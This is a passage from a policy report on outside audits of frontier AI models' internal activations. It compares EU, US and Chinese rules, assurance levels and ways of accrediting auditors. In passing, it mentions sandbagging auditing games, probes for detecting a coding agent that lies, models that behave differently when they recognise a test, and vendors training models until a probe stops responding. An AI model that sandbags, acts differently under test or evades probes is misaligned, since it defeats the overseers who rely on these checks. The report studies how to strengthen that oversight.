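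If auditors didn't need a licence, more of them could start work quickly, at a time when few people have the skills. But evidence from a model's activations is unusually easy to misread, and customers would have no simple way to tell whether an auditor had measured a probe's error rates.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | Must an outsider examine the model? | Does it provide for access to internals? | Who can compel access? |
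|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | No | No | The Commission, using Article 92 |
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation (in force) | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate it | Yes, including weights and system state | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, with two exemptions | Yes, "as appropriate" | Nobody under the Code itself |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outsider must assess the company's controls | No | Nobody |
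| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | CAISI may | Reduced safeguards, but no stated access to activations | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No right of access for auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | No right of access for auditors |

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, would be the closest equivalent to Article 92. They require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspecting authorities and to give those authorities technical support. The rules don't mention activations and give private auditors no rights.

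None of these laws or standards specifies how to audit activations or what result counts as passing. Even Article 92, the strongest of them, leaves the method to the Commission and its experts.

### Standards that could fill the gap

#### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These are separate from the similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see.

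At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the vendor and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading vendors to reach AAL-2 in the near term. At that level, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the vendor's statements and look more at the company as a whole. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the vendor. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

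The scheme includes access to model internals in proportion to an audit's scope and level, but reading activations doesn't by itself raise the level. If an auditor runs a probe through an interface the vendor operates, the result still depends heavily on the vendor's honesty. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need something like an enclave, with proof that the weights inside it match those of the product.

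The assurance levels don't specify a method for examining activations or a passing score. Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process, but they would let auditors choose their methods and define their own metrics. An auditor should therefore state the assurance level and the probe's error rates separately, because a high level wouldn't make an inaccurate probe reliable.

#### AEF-1 and the formal standards bodies

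The AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition of assessment organisations that includes METR and AVERI. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, transparency and independence, but it doesn't prescribe how to interpret activations.

The forum went further in September 2026, when it published an open letter on embedded evaluators, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum wants evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and tools as a company's internal assessors, along with access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also wants each vendor to admit several evaluators with different specialities. One of them could be an interpretability team, which would be more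 realistic than expecting every evaluator to build its own probes.

International standards bodies have concentrated on how companies manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. A certificate is evidence that a vendor has a process for managing risk, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the vendor's coding agent lies.

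European standards bodies are also writing standards for the AI Act. Most of this work concerns high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, rather than the general-purpose models they are built on. Under the Act, vendors of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a European standard for those models. Such a standard could specify how to calibrate a probe and report its errors, but nobody has published one.

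#### Who checks the auditors

The White House accord requires an auditor but doesn't create a body to accredit auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out this gap and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and has certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, so it would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. It is still a good question, because vendors choose their own auditors.

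Brundage and colleagues propose two remedies. One is an accreditation programme with tiers and endorsements for specialities. The other is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

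An accrediting body could require auditors to pass a test before endorsing them for activation-level work. It could prepare 20 versions of open models, ten with a planted flaw and ten without, and ask candidates to say whether each one is flawed. A candidate guessing at random would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. Many capable auditors might fail at first. In the sandbagging game, the UK AI Security Institute's blue team ended with two correct verdicts out of five. Passing would show only that an auditor could find flaws like the planted ones, so the body would have to keep changing them.

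### Whether to mandate access to internals now

According to the European think tank interface, mandatory outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure in the Code of Practice when EU officials and experts were drafting it. Industry representatives opposed it, while interface supported it as a way to protect citizens and help European innovation, comparing AI models to products such as syringes and boilers. The dispute was about outside assessment of any kind, and both sides have more to gain or lose when assessors get access to internals.

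A legal minimum for auditor access would remove the advantage a company gains by refusing access while its rivals grant it. It would also give vendors a reason to build the interfaces auditors need, which Apollo says companies should be building today.

Methods for examining model internals are still immature, and outsiders can't show that these methods work on leading closed models without access to them. Lawmakers who wait for that evidence may therefore wait a long time.

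The main argument against a mandate is that it could write a poor method into law. Opinions about the best tool have changed within a couple of years. A law passed in 2024 might have required vendors to supply sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's researchers made a lower priority in 2025. Verbalisers have since attracted much of the attention.

A pass mark could do even more damage. In the earlier comparison of two equally honest agents, the better probe flagged 1.89% of one agent's transcripts and the worse probe flagged 1.39% of the other's. If the law allowed at most 1.5%, the first agent would fail and the second would pass. Vendors would then have a reason to prefer worse probes, or to train their models until the probe stopped responding. Brundage and colleagues worry more generally that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind the industry.

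Critics of a mandate can also question whether examining activations is the best use of an auditor's limited time, because auditors in the experiments so far often learned more from fine-tuning, training data or control over the start of a reply. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but don't replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. This is true, but the internal teams' advantage is as much a reason to give outsiders more information as to rely on them less.

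Most of these objections apply to a law that prescribes a tool or a score, and much less to one that requires access and lets auditors choose the tool. The EU's regulation takes the second approach for the Commission, and lawmakers could extend it to accredited private auditors. Vendors of the most capable models would have to be able to return activations from chosen layers, in a secure setting, for prompts the auditor supplies. Auditors would have to publish their error rates, and a high probe score alone wouldn't count as a violation.

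Such a law would still cost vendors money and create some security risk, and few auditors could make good use of access to model internals at first. Lawmakers could limit the cost and risk by granting access only to check claims for which a model's behaviour is poor evidence, such as a claim that it doesn't act differently when it recognises a test.

Governments could also start with the AI they buy. Apollo suggests writing access into the evaluation frameworks that the US government uses when it buys frontier AI for high-stakes work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, especially for health and defence. This would be weaker than a legal duty, because a vendor could refuse and lose the contract. But if a tool turns out not to work, an agency can revise its terms for the next contract much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.
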